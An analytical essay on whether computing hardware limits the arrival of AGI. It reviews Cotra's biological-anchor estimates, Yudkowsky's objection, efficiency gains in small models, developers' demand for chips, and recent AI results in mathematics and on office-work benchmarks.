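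The "evolution anchor" instead counts all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Her total is 10^41 FLOP, which is 10^17 times the lifetime sum. If neurons have existed for 600 million years, that works out at roughly 5,000 FLOP/s per animal.

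Between these extremes, Cotra estimated the cost of training an artificial network that does as much computation as a brain. The calculation has the form

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (number of data points).

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for a language model means three or four words. The number of data points depends on how many parameters the network has. The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is how much the model must process before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. For a true-or-false question, it might be the question's length. For a skill whose results show only after years, it could be 10^9 subjective seconds. Another anchor gives the network only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and assumes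 a long horizon.

The table gives Cotra's medians and the weight she put on each anchor. The last column shows how long the training would take on all the AI chips sold by 2025 if they ran at the speed Meta reported. Together, those chips use as much power as 17 million H100s.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Time on all AI chips sold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 17 days |
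| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 480 years |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 4,800 years |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 140,000 years |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 48 million years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 480 billion years |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor is much too low. She did not expect anyone to wait 480 years, because she assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that developers would spend more. In her model, transformative AI had an 8% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 47% chance of arriving before 2050.

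So with the algorithms of 2020, she put most of her probability on training that no existing hardware could complete. These figures all start from estimates of the brain's computation but differ by a factor of 10^13, so the result depends much less on how much the brain computes than on how the machine learns.

### Past one lifetime of computation

AI training runs passed the brain's lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP years ago. According to Epoch AI, Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train its 2022 language model PaLM. Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. At the training speed Meta has reported for H100s, that is about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 350 lifetimes. Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, but the power these runs draw has been doubling every year and chips have improved, so the largest runs of 2026 probably use around 10^27 FLOP.

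Even Cotra's adjusted figure of 10^28 operations may soon be affordable. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At Epoch AI's data-centre costs of about $1.70 an hour per H100, that would pay for enough H100 time to perform 8 × 10^27 operations. Newer chips would do more for the money, though most of this spending surely went on serving customers and on experiments.

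None of these training runs produced an AGI, so a lifetime's worth of computation isn't enough with present methods. But the anchor assumed a machine that learns as efficiently as a person, so its failure shows that current algorithms learn less efficiently. A better algorithm might still reach AGI with 10^24 FLOP. The failure is good evidence for the optimists' view that an algorithm is missing, as long as Carlsmith's central estimate is about right. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of his main range, Grok 4 used only three or four lifetimes of computation. At Madhavan's 10^18, the largest training runs are only now reaching one lifetime.

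The models are inefficient partly in how much text they need. Someone who heard 200 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear about a billion words in 20 years. The 30 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth are at least 15,000 times as many. A child also learns from seeing and touching things and from finding out what happens when it acts, which a count of words leaves out. Models may need so much text partly because text conveys these experiences only indirectly. If so, better data could bring some of the gains that people expect from better algorithms.

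The lifetime anchor also leaves out what a person has at birth. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, but it took natural selection hundreds of millions of years to produce. A child may need so little training because evolution had already produced a good learning algorithm and useful starting assumptions. Engineers don't have to repeat all of evolution's search, since they can copy ideas from biology and use methods far more efficient than random mutation. But they still have to find the algorithm, and the lifetime anchor doesn't include that effort.

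### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the practice of predicting AGI from the brain's computation in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that the computation an AGI needs depends on its design, and that brains and machines would use computation too differently for one to predict the other. It would be similarly absurd to conclude that AGI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts because a brain runs on 20 watts.

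According to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page on the blogger Scott Alexander's account of the dispute, Yudkowsky expected Cotra's estimate to fail as all the earlier ones had. Those forecasts had put AGI too early, however, whereas he thought hers might put it too late. He took this difference seriously, but judged that new methods were more likely to speed AI up than to slow it down. He also reluctantly offered his own biological argument, that Moravec's forecast went wrong because it ignored training, and that the right anchor for training lies somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. Evolution finds good designs by blind chance, whereas a child is already an intelligent learner who gets as much as possible out of each experience.

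That range covers 17 powers of ten, so it is hardly a forecast. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that a method too crude to predict a particular year can still show that some dates are implausibly early or late. He was answering sceptics in general, but his reply fits Yudkowsky's objection too.

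Neither end of Cotra's range is a firm bound, though. A machine might learn more efficiently than a child and need less than 10^24 FLOP. Training could also take more computation than the evolution anchor, which counts only what happens inside nervous systems. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating the world in which the animals lived, competed and died.

So far, the evidence supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that the estimates were too high. Under Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress, the requirements should have fallen by a factor of four to eight in six years. Even then, the short-horizon anchor would require more than 10^31 FLOP, at least ten thousand times the compute of the largest training runs of 2026, which have already produced models that do original mathematics. If a successor to these models turns out to be an AGI, its training compute will have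 been closest to the anchor that Cotra trusted least.

### Better software on the same chips

Small models provide the best evidence that better software can get more out of hardware already in use. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, costing less than $2,500, could match the leading models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in December 2024. Seven months later, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74%.

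Some of Epoch AI's data compare models of nearly the same size, which can run on similar hardware. Mistral 7B, released in October 2023, scored 18% on the same questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. In March 2025 another LG model, with 7.8 billion parameters, scored 62.6%. Both fit easily on the same card. The newer model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so it uses more computation per question, but this requires more time rather than a better card.

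These gains may look larger than they are, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Epoch AI thinks the lag in practical work may be somewhat longer. Some of the ability of small models also comes from training done on big computers. One 8-billion-parameter model in the comparison, which scored 61%, was trained on the output of DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model. The RTX 5090 can therefore run models with abilities that could never have been developed on it, and the gap between the hardware needed to run a model and the hardware needed to train it has not narrowed.

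In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured this progress as the share of questions answered successfully divided by the average power drawn. They ran more than 20 small models on eight accelerators and gave them about a million standalone questions, half of them from real ChatGPT conversations and most of the rest testing reasoning. They counted an answer to a conversational question as a success if another model judged it at least as good as a much larger model's. The table shows the best pair of model and machine from each year. The last column is the success rate divided by the intelligence per watt.

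| Year | Model and machine | Success rate | Intelligence per watt | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B on a Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on an RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.0018 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on an Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.0042 | 171 W |

Intelligence per watt, the success rate divided by power, rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models, which raised the success rate, and 1.7 to better hardware, which lowered the power. If the success rate is divided by energy per question instead, the improvement is 18-fold. Hardware then accounts for most of it, a factor of 5.9, because the newer machines also answer faster.

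Software and hardware gains are harder to separate than these factors suggest, because the models and the machines changed together. In compressed form, Mixtral fits in 24 gigabytes of memory, while GPT-OSS-120B needs a machine with up to 128, so part of the improvement in models depended on having more memory. The step from 2023 to 2024 is more convincing evidence of software progress, because Llama 3.1 has about a sixth of Mixtral's parameters and succeeded twice as often.

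Intelligence per watt will also soon be useless for tracking better models on these questions, because even a perfect model could raise the 2025 success rate by only a factor of 1.4. The measure gives every correct answer the same weight, however hard the question. The study tested mainly single questions, and small models improved much more slowly on the hardest reasoning problems. It therefore shows rapid progress towards doing ordinary work with little power, but offers little evidence on whether small machines are approaching general intelligence.

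### Developers still want more chips

The companies with the best algorithms are buying hardware faster than ever, which they would have little reason to do if algorithms were the only obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that more computation has driven much of AI's progress, and that much of the research has gone into general methods for using more of it.

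Google DeepMind's account of Gemini 4 Argon, its leading model of October 2026, supports this. The model scored above the company's trend of steady improvement. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company attributed the result to more computing power and its own greater investment, and saw no significant speed-up from AI doing its own research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI research as a whole has not accelerated significantly, and that people remain involved even where AI has automated some of the work. The company hasn't separated the effect of the extra chips from that of the extra people and effort.

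By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, was calling AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This is compatible with the earlier account if AI has sped up parts of the work but not the whole. If AI becomes good at research, the distinction between hardware and software will matter less, because a company could use spare chips to search for better algorithms.

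So far the results of that search are mixed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of improvements to algorithms as of August. It called this something of a puzzle, since a January study had used a simple model and very little computation to improve on the best known results for all five problems in the study. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether leading models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The tested models' best attempts achieved 15% of its improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

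Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview reported in Chinese by 龙 in *谷歌CEO最新访谈* that every company would like twice the computing power it had planned for, and that Google's cloud business was giving up revenue so that its researchers could have more. But much of the chip shortage comes from customers, who put 25 trillion tokens through Gemini 4 Argon in its first 72 hours, nearly as many as Meta used to train Llama 4 Behemoth. A shortage caused by so many users doesn't show that a single AGI would need more hardware than exists. Pichai also thought that some scarcity helped researchers by pushing them to find more efficient algorithms, such as ones that use less memory.

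Reasoning models show how closely progress in hardware and software depend on each other. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length before answering. Teaching a model to reason is an advance in software, but it works by using more computation on each question, so it would have helped much less on the chips of 2015.

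### Theorems and office work

Hardly anyone can say how much hardware an AGI needs, but we can now see what existing hardware does. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

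People once often cited original mathematics as something machines could not do, and these systems do it in ordinary data centres. This rules out the strongest claims that present hardware is inadequate, at least for this kind of thinking, but it doesn't show that the same hardware could run an AGI.

Other tests show large gaps in AI models' ability to do everyday work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its own employees on any task, though two of the models had the highest scores on its index of ability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

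Results on freelance work are similar, but progress has been faster. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, on which human judges compared AI's work with a professional's. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of the projects, while the best result was 2.5% when the test first appeared. Part of the improvement came from the better supporting software that the newer models used.

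### Which limits look like hardware?

Today's models mostly fail by finishing quickly and getting the work wrong. If the only problem were weak hardware, they would do the work correctly but take too long. A model that stops after its first attempt has the chips available to make a second. The models that Owen and Bye tested had thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and it wasn't enough. For these failures, the hardware needed to run a model is probably not the main limit.

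Training hardware is harder to rule out as a limit. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might learn to criticise its first attempt or to recognise an important finding. Newer models have been better at freelance work, but developers have increased computation and improved their methods at the same time, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributed. To separate the two, someone would have to train a model with the methods of 2026 and the amount of computation used in 2023, then test it on the same projects.

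Learning after training looks more like a software problem than a hardware one. Developers lack a dependable way to decide which parameters to change, and no one has shown that chips are too slow for a model to learn while in use. A model can keep notes or reread earlier work, but this is a poor substitute for practice. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's founder, names memory and reliability among his main research interests, according to Turing Post.

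A solution could still require much more hardware. Suppose a model has 10^12 parameters of one byte each, which fit on 13 H100s and are shared by all users. If learning on the job changed only 1% of them, each user would need 10 gigabytes of private parameters. A thousand people using the model at once would need another 125 H100s to hold what their copies had learned. A company replacing skilled workers could afford that, but the provider of a free chatbot with a billion users couldn't afford as much hardware per user.

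The difference between mathematics and office work may also come from training. Computers can check many proofs, so developers can let a model attempt a huge number of problems and reinforce whatever succeeds. OpenAI could also accept failure on nine problems out of ten, because it could discard the failures. But no program can reliably judge whether a research report chose the right findings, and the consequences of a business decision may take years to appear.

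Cotra's horizon length describes this difficulty. The longer it takes to tell whether a model has done well, the more computation each piece of feedback requires. She estimates that training a brain-sized network takes 10^32 FLOP with a short horizon and 10^37 FLOP with a long one. People learn such skills from a few years of experience, so a method that needs much less computation must exist. Until someone finds it, developers can try to compensate with more chips, which will make a software problem look like a hardware shortage.
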